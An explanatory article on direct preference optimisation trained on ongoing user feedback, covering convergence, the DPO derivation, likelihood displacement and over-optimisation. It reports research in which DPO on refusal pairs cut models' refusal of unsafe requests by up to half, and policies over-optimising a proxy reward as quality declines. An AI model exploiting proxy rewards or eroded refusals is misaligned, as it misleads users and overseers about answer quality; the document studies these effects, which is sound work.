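# Direct preference optimisation on ongoing user feedback, and whether the learned policy converges

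## What the feedback loop is and what convergence would mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A person picks one of two answers to the same request, and training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for an older one. Many developers have since adopted it. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

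The original method trains the model once, on preference data collected beforehand. Online variants repeat the training in a loop. The model answers users, developers turn the users' reactions into new preference data, and the model trains on that data before answering again. Whether this loop converges, and whether it converges on what users prefer, depends as much on the users and the data as on the algorithm.

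### Policies, comparisons and scores

Given a prompt (the text a user types), a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy, and training changes its probabilities.

Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant has only three possible answers. Answer A summarises the letter, B praises it and corrects two commas, and C points out that it never mentions a qualification the job advert asks for. Before any training on feedback, the policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

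A comparison is a prompt with two answers, one of which somebody preferred. It carries only relative information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

To get from a pile of comparisons to something a policy can maximise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

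$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Suppose B scores 1, A scores 0 and C scores −1. Then people prefer B to A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and prefer B to C 88% of the time. Adding ten to all three scores would not change either probability, so comparisons can rank answers but can't show whether any of them is good. The model also requires a consistent ranking. If a group has cyclic preferences, such as B over A, A over C and C over B, no set of scores fits them.

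The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far training has moved the policy. It is zero when the old and new policies give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers the old one rarely gave. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In the letter example, a policy that always gave B would be 1.2 units from the starting policy, and one that always gave C, which was rarer to begin with, would be 2.3 units away.

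### The older recipe and its target

DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm sampled answers from the policy, scored them with the reward model and made high-scoring answers more likely.

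That last stage included a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model, which served as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for such a penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The quantity to maximise is therefore

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the reference model}$$

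where beta (β) sets the weight on staying close. For any given scores, reference model and beta, exactly one policy maximises this. It is the target policy, and it has a simple form: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply by e raised to the power score/β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the letter example with beta at 0.5, the target policy gives B 78% of the time, A 21% and C about 0.5%. DPO aims at the same target but needs no separate reward model, because it expresses the score through the policy's own probabilities.

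### One turn of the loop

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a feedback loop around a shopping assistant that runs on a language model small enough for a phone or laptop. The assistant attempts 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts in words to each attempt. In one version, a second, frozen model reads the request and the reaction, then classifies the reaction as approval, rejection or too unclear to use. After a rejection, the assistant gets one retry, with a hint. If the second model classifies the reaction to the retry as approval, the two attempts form a comparison, with the retry as the preferred answer. At night, the assistant trains on the day's approved attempts by imitation and on the comparisons by DPO, with beta at 0.1. The next day, the updated assistant attempts 30 new tasks, and its answers provide the next night's training data.

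Loops of this kind are older than DPO. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one at Anthropic that used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two answers at each step. Roughly every week, the researchers updated the reward model and the policy, then had the crowdworkers compare answers from the new policy.

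Theorists simplify the loop further. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each round draws prompts, samples two answers to each from the current policy, obtains a preference for every pair and runs DPO on that batch. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next batch.

The feedback loop differs from training once on a fixed dataset in two ways. The obvious one is the source of the answers. In a fixed dataset, the starting policy determines which answers people compare. With the letter prompt, only 6% of randomly drawn pairs would set B against C, however long training went on. In a loop, the newest policy supplies the answers, so people compare an answer more often if training has made it more common and less often if training has made it rarer. This helps when the policy is moving toward the target,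 because feedback concentrates on the answers that matter there. When the policy is moving elsewhere, the comparisons that could correct it become scarce.

The other difference is that the model can change how people behave. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, says this of chatbots and AI assistants, as well as recommendation engines, whose users click on what the engine ranks highly. Each round of the loop therefore minimises a new loss that the previous round's policy helped to determine, whereas training on a fixed dataset minimises the same loss throughout.

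### Four things "converge" can mean

The weakest meaning of convergence is that the policy stops changing. Hardt defines a stable point as a fixed point of retraining, where training on the data that follow a model's deployment produces the same model again. A developer can check for this without knowing what users prefer. However, retraining can fail to reach a stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) contains a simple problem in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that cyclic preferences can keep rounds of preference training rotating in a similar way.

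Kim and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a loop converges when the learned policy approaches the target policy. This standard is precise, but the target depends on the starting reference model, the choice of beta, and the source of the feedback. If another AI model gives feedback in place of the users, the target reflects that model's preferences rather than the users'.

Informally, a model has converged on what users like when it always gives the answer they most often prefer. For the letter prompt, that answer is B, but the target policy still gives A about a fifth of the time. Lowering beta narrows this gap (at 0.1, the target policy gives B more than 99.9% of the time) but also reduces variety, which a user may well want when asking for a cat name, for example.

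In the most demanding sense, convergence means that the policy serves what users would want on reflection. Ouyang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A comparison records a revealed preference, formed in the moment by someone who may lack the relevant facts. The letter's author likes B today but would have chosen C if they had known that the missing qualification would cost them the interview. Kongsilp observed this gap when simulated customers who could not see whether the assistant had done the job sometimes thanked it for failures.

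A policy can stop changing without meeting any of the other three standards. Suppose the first few rounds on the letter prompt were small, and A happened to win most of its comparisons, until the policy gave A every time. The developer now samples two answers and gets A twice. The user has nothing to choose between, the comparison contains no information, and the DPO update leaves the policy where it was. The next round goes the same way. (A real model never gives B a probability of exactly zero, but at one in a million no round of ordinary size will include it.)

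| Policy for the letter prompt | A: summary | B: praise | C: missing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stuck policy, no longer changing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Target policy, beta 0.5 | 21% | 78% | 0.5% |
| Only the answer most often preferred | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| What the user would want on reflection | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In related work on retraining, *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged, from optimal models, which perform best on the data that their own deployment produces. It treats the two as distinct in general. In the table, a loop that reaches its target policy cuts the useful answer C from 10% to 0.5%, so a loop that succeeds by the technical standard can move the policy away from what the user would want on reflection.

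### Whose preferences

All of these meanings except the first refer to somebody's preferences. With paid labellers, we can at least say whose. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as mostly English-speaking contractors who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The contractors followed the researchers' written instructions, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. All three groups shaped the result, and the researchers say they aligned the model to these people, not to human values at large.

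A loop that runs on users' own reactions draws on a larger and less clearly defined group, most of which gives no feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart reaction. They used these reactions to train a reward model instead of using DPO. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant. Developers using a workplace chat tool gave feedback more often, but still gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025).

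The people who react are unlikely to be a representative sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the assistant, recommendations and personal writing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and attributes this to satisfied users often just leaving. Others want to complain but can't find the words. Participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they knew what they wanted but not how to phrase it so that the model would understand.

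A loop that learns "what users prefer" ordinarily learns the preferences of the users who reacted, weighted by how often each reacted. Developers can limit the influence of heavy users by capping how much data each one contributes, as Ouyang and colleagues did by keeping at most 200 prompts per user. Developers can also try to infer preferences from what silent users do next, though this involves guessing. Pooling the data also hides disagreement. If 73% of comparisons favour B over A, every user may lean mildly towards B, or 27% of users may firmly want A, and the Bradley-Terry scores would be the same in either case.

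## How the method trains on comparisons without a separate reward model

The target policy has a simple formula, but a developer cannot apply it directly to a language model. The formula requires a score for every answer, and users supply only comparisons. Its last step, rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one, requires a sum over every possible answer. That sum is easy with three answers to the letter prompt, but a real model picks each word or word fragment from tens of thousands of options, so the sum has more terms than any computer could add. The older method handles both problems with a reward model and reinforcement learning, while DPO rearranges the formula so that the sum cancels out.

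### From the target policy to the loss

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and s(y) for the score, which most papers call the reward. (All three also depend on the prompt.) Training should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,s(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the policy, and the second term is the KL penalty written out. Now define

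$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the objective by β and substituting this definition turns it into

$$\log Z-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when π = π*, where the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero. The policy π* is the target policy, and Z is its normalising constant.

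Rafailov and colleagues took this much from earlier work. Their own step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy that it produces:

$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

In the letter example, where β is 0.5, the target policy raised B from 30% to 78%, cut A from 60% to 21% and cut C from 10% to about 0.5%. Multiplying the logarithm of each new-to-old probability ratio by β, before rounding, gives 0.48 for B, −0.52 for A and −1.52 for C. Adding β log Z, which is 0.52 here, recovers the original scores of 1 for B, 0 for A and −1 for C.

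Without the 0.52, the three numbers still have the right gaps between them, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing else. When two answers to the same prompt go into that model, β log Z appears in both scores and cancels. Let y_w be the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Then

$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

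The formula links the target policy, which nobody has, to people's choices, which developers can collect. To estimate the target policy, put the policy in training in its place and adjust it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

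over all comparisons in the dataset. This is the DPO loss. It needs four numbers per comparison, the log-probabilities of two answers under two models, and a language model computes each by adding up the log-probabilities of the words and word fragments in the answer. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. (Any particular long answer is very improbable. A log-probability of −20 is about one in 500 million.) Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled chance of the recorded choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some training, both log-probabilities stand at −19. With beta at 0.1, the result is:

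| Answer | Reference | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −20 | −19 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Rejected | −18 | −19 | −1 | −0.1 |

The reward gap is 0.2, so the modelled preference is σ(0.2), or about 0.55, and the loss is −log 0.55, or about 0.60. The policy now gives the two answers equal probability, but the modelled preference is still slightly above 50% because implicit rewards measure change from the reference. With a smaller beta, the policy must move further from the reference to model the same preference. A modelled preference of 73% requires a gap of 1, and at beta 0.1 this means the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must rise by a factor of about 22,000 from their value under the reference.

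The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

$$-\beta\;\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the two answers. A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is the chance, according to the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would have won. In the worked pair it has slipped from 0.50 to 0.45. If the implicit rewards had the order wrong by 3 points it would be 0.95, and if they had it right by 3 points it would be 0.05. Training thus concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate.

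The factor never reaches zero, so a single comparison keeps widening the reward gap between the two answers for as long as training lasts. Disagreement among users stops the gap from growing. Suppose 100 users compare A with B and 60 choose A. Once the reward gap reaches 0.41, each vote for A has weight 0.4 and each vote for B has weight 0.6. The two sides then balance (60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6), and the gap stops changing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a more general version, in which a step raises an answer's probability when people choose it more often than the current policy implies. An answer that never appears in the data provides no signal.

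### How beta turns a majority into near-certainty

At that resting point, the loss models a 60% preference for A, which matches the users' split exactly. How often the policy gives A also depends on the reference and β. If the reference gives A and B equally often, the odds of A under the target policy are the users' odds, 1.5 to 1, raised to the power 1/β. The policy then gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, and 69% of the time when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, the default in the original paper, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

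So DPO reproduces the users' split only when beta is 1 and the reference is even. If the reference gave B 80% of the time, the target policy at beta 1 would give A just 27% of the time, although most users prefer A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, in training with a reward model, the policy matches people's preferences if it maximises the score plus its own entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With an even reference, the KL penalty is a constant minus the entropy, so an entropy weight of one corresponds to a beta of 1.

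Whether the policy should match the split in user preferences depends on why users disagree. If A is correct and 40% of users chose B because they missed an error in it, producing A 98% of the time is better than producing it 60% of the time. If A and B are two styles of writing, a policy that produces A 98% of the time rarely gives the minority the style they prefer. Beta has the same effect in both cases, and developers usually choose its value for training performance.

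### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using a fixed dataset for each and models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in the older approach.

The closest test of the algebra was a task with a known scoring rule. A small model, GPT-2 large, continued film reviews from their opening words, and an automatic classifier scored how positive the result was. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and turned them into six comparisons per opening. They ran 22 training runs across several methods, measuring the score and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher score than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.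 Both methods optimise the same objective, so DPO's advantage came from optimising it more effectively.

The experiment on summarising Reddit posts used real human preferences as training data and GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When DPO's and PPO's summaries were compared directly, human judges chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the researchers asked it to consider conciseness and 47% when they did not. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

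The last task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the ones people had preferred in the test data. It roughly matched a procedure that used far more computation, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak here, since the researchers had only a publicly available PPO model and could not get it to outperform the base model it was trained from.

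Lambert summarises several later comparisons that put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, and adds that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models on school maths problems with checkable answers. With 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on fresh answers solved 58% of the test problems and DPO solved 49%. Li also tried 20 versions of the DPO loss at that size, and none significantly beat the original. One of them, SimPO, scored 11.5 points below DPO, but with 7 billion parameters it scored higher, at 86% against 84%. This reversal is a good reason not to trust rankings of these methods from a single model size, although maths scores are a poor measure of how well a method learns users' tastes.

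### What disappears and what stays

DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning stage. The policy does not have to generate answers during training, because the loss uses only answers already in the dataset. The reference model is still necessary, but a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, any set of reward scores corresponds to exactly one policy, and scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt correspond to the same policy. Fitting the policy therefore still fits a reward model, in another form. The method also still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which requires a consistent ranking.

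The derivation also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others too. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest set of scores that the policy can express, and that which set is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

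Their example has three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the reference policy produces with equal probability. The trained policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely. If every comparison sets the middle answer against the worst, people choose the middle one 73% of the time, so DPO raises the parameter. At beta 1, the middle answer ends at 67%, the worst at 24% and the best at 9%, and the average score falls from 1 to 0.85. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data without errors. If every comparison had set the best answer against the middle one, the best would have ended at 51%.

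An accurate separate reward model would avoid this failure, because it would rate the best answer highest whether or not the policy could easily produce it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the two approaches agree under ideal conditions but can differ, even with infinite data, when the policy or the reward model is too limited. A one-parameter policy is a drastic simplification, and neither result shows how large the error is in a working assistant. But the dependence on pair frequencies matters in a feedback loop, where those frequencies change from round to round.

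Gopalan and colleagues propose fixing this with AuxDPO, which gives every comparison two extra adjustable numbers to account for the part of the score that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-judged comparisons, and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. The model answered 39% correctly after AuxDPO, compared with 27% after ordinary DPO and 25% before either.

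### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss does not require the preferred answer's probability to rise. In the worked pair, if both log-probabilities had fallen to −25 instead of meeting at −19, the reward gap would still be 0.2 and the loss still 0.60. The preferred answer would be about 150 times less likely than under the reference, and the lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody had compared.

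In practice, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper reproduced this by training models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one word as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. The preferred word's probability fell in every run, by between 21 and 96 percentage points. Some of the falls were harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained from it. In a more harmful case, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

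The cause is how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A DPO step pushes the model along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected word's. When the preferred word is "No" and the rejected word is "Never", the subtraction removes what the two share, including much of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remainder can point towards an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of both texts. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on pairs with higher scores produced larger drops in the probability of the preferred answers.

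The researchers then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, which both models already did most of the time. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a test set, a judge model marked which answers were refusals, and the researchers labelled refusals as preferred. After each model was trained on its own answers, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the smaller Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers had been refusals, so most of the training consisted of preferring one refusal to another. A feedback loop can easily produce data like this, because a model's two sampled answers become more alike as the model becomes more consistent.

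Researchers disagree about the remedy. Pal and colleagues (2024), in their paper on the Smaug models, blamed pairs that differ by only a few characters and proposed changing the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate preferred answers prevented the drop in refusals, but they got higher refusal rates by discarding the 95% of comparisons with the most similar answers. When they kept much more than 15% of the comparisons, the drop returned.

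Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a fall in the probability of preferred answers is not proof of damage. Developers usually train the reference model to imitate the preferred answers before DPO begins. Those answers are then typical of the reference model, so almost any move away from it makes them less likely on average. In the paper's experiments, quality at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and only later declined. This argument does not account for the similar falls that Razin and colleagues found in models without any imitation stage, nor does it explain where the lost probability goes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points to maths and reasoning as areas where displacement does harm, because most alternatives to the few correct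 answers are wrong.

Later work shows that the effect persists. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test prompts as well as training prompts. In one experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.99% of the preferred answers that became less likely during the first pass through the data became even less likely in the second. A modified loss cut that to 10.91%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely in a small model, while outputs that were already likely became more so, an early step towards losing variety. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a variant of DPO with an added imitation term. The term largely stopped the preferred answers from becoming less likely, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

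### When more training makes the answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a well-known problem with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate it. Training a policy too hard to score well on the second model can lower its score on the first. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might have avoided this problem. The 2023 DPO paper noted a slight decline late in training and left open whether this was the same problem.

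Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint (a small beta) mostly peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, and the smallest model began to decline almost at once. Neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ordered correctly tracked the quality of the summaries, so neither gave a useful warning of the decline.

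The explanation is that more than one policy can minimise the loss. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C equally often, and the data contain two comparisons between A and B, with each winning once. A policy that gives A and B half the time each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives A and B 0.1% each and C, which appears in no comparison, 99.8%. The older method samples answers from the policy and uses them to measure the KL divergence from the reference, so it would penalise the second policy. DPO never measures that divergence. Beta appears only inside the reward gap, and the gap between A and B is zero under both policies. With enough comparisons among all the answers, the target policy would be the only minimum, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of what a model could write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*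 (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that answers from an old policy regulate the current one poorly, and proposes reweighting them.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models when they trained several with 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data, then fell well below their peak. The usual safeguard, stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, picked a worse version of the model than the best one available. To stop at the right moment, a developer has to generate answers and have somebody judge them.

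In the theory of Barla and colleagues, the problem is coverage. The guarantee for plain DPO requires data that cover every policy the model might become, including bad ones, whereas a method that distrusts unfamiliar answers needs data covering only the good policy it aims to match. To build such a method, they split the comparisons into separate parts, trained a DPO-style model on each, and gave every answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigned to it, after rescaling. An answer that one model favours by accident therefore gets little weight. With enough models, the win rate rose and stayed up. Their proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers. The procedure also produces a group of models instead of a single new one, which they say makes it unsuitable as an intermediate step in training, and every round of a feedback loop except the last is such a step.

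New comparisons address the gap in the data more directly. If the policy in a feedback loop drifts towards C, users start to receive C and can reject it, but only after the policy has changed.

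## Turning users' reactions into training comparisons

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, but most user reactions in a live product concern a single answer. The prompts must match for the constant β log Z to cancel, so a developer can't pair a thumbs-up on one user's letter with a thumbs-down on another user's recipe. The developer has to get the other half of the comparison some other way, and every way of supplying it adds an assumption about what users want.

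### What each reaction reveals

| Reaction | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two displayed answers | Which of the two the user preferred | Whether either was good |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of an answer, or of the whole conversation | The reason, and what the user would have preferred |
| Asking for another answer | The first answer did not settle the matter | What was wrong with it, and whether the new one is better |
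| Editing the answer | A version the user was willing to keep | Whether the changes correct mistakes or add facts only the user knew |
| Complaining in a follow-up message | What was missing, often in some detail | Whether other people with the same request would want the change |
| Continuing or leaving | Whether the user had a reason to go on | Whether they left satisfied or gave up, and whether they stayed out of interest or because the answer failed |

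Complaints are far more common than ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried the same request again with some feedback, and in 4.8% they repeated it without adding anything. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to rate or compare answers at 1–3%.

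Complaints are harder to identify than ratings, though. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. The model caught only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained no feedback.

### Finding or writing the other answer

Users judge both answers in a comparison only when the two are displayed side by side. Both answers can come from the current policy, which makes the data on-policy. However, users have to read twice as much, and asking them to compare may change who takes part. Liu and colleagues contrast WildChat, whose users wanted everyday tasks done, with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

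A conversation sometimes already contains a comparison, when the user complains about one answer and is satisfied with the model's next attempt. Such cases are rare, and Wang and colleagues found only 491 among 88,920 conversations. The two answers also respond to different prompts, because the prompt for the second includes the complaint. To use the pair, a developer has to treat the second answer as if the model had written it in response to the original request.

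When users complain but never receive a better answer, a language model can write one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found at least one sign in about 13% of conversations, then summarised what each of these users wanted. The criticised answer became the rejected answer in a comparison, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer with the summary in its instructions. In other versions, the model in training wrote both answers but was given the summary only for the preferred one. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so the researchers discarded pairs that failed a GPT-4 check.

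The researchers trained three small models by imitation and then by DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of that gain did not depend on user feedback, since Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on UltraFeedback prompts for which GPT-4 wrote and judged both answers. The benefit of user feedback was clearer on held-out conversations in which users had complained. The judge preferred the Llama 3 trained on user feedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time.

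In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote its own answers in response to users' complaints, so no stronger model was needed to write them. DPO then trained Llama to prefer the rewrites. (The complaints were originally about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had replaced with Llama's.) In a control, Llama wrote new answers without seeing the complaints. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's originals by predicting how each user would rate them. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training, 46.3% after the control and 52.0% after training on the complaint-guided rewrites. Without a reward model to filter the training comparisons, the gain on this test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

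Liu and colleagues had less success with users' complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, with or without seeing the criticism, and two 7-billion-parameter models were then trained to imitate the rewrites, without DPO. Showing the rewriter the criticism improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users. On WildBench, Mistral 7B trained on WildChat conversations scored 51.7 when the rewriter had not seen the criticism and 31.8 when it had. It scored 56.2 when the rewritten answers came from randomly chosen conversations instead. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

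### What a complaint tells the model

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such disappointing results come from poor judging rather than poor feedback. They planted errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts, for instance by swapping a cause and its effect. Other models then revised the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's correction. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with the correction and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3 8B fixed 78% with it and 43% without. A message stating only that something was wrong improved the results by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

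A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each pair of revisions. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the version written without feedback 38% of the time and the version written with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Feedback had led to more substantive changes, but the judge tended to prefer stylistic ones. The judge did worse on complaints from real conversations, choosing the version that addressed the complaint 34% of the time. That figure is less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

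The experiment revised answers without training on them, so it does not prove that DPO would have learned the corrections. But it is a reason to distrust any method that uses a model to filter or rank rewritten answers. The filter in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* made the feedback usable, but a similar filter may also discard corrections that only the user could have supplied.

A complaint can also apply to one user but not to others who make the same request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a comparison built from that complaint teaches the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined, a model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to all users with the same request.

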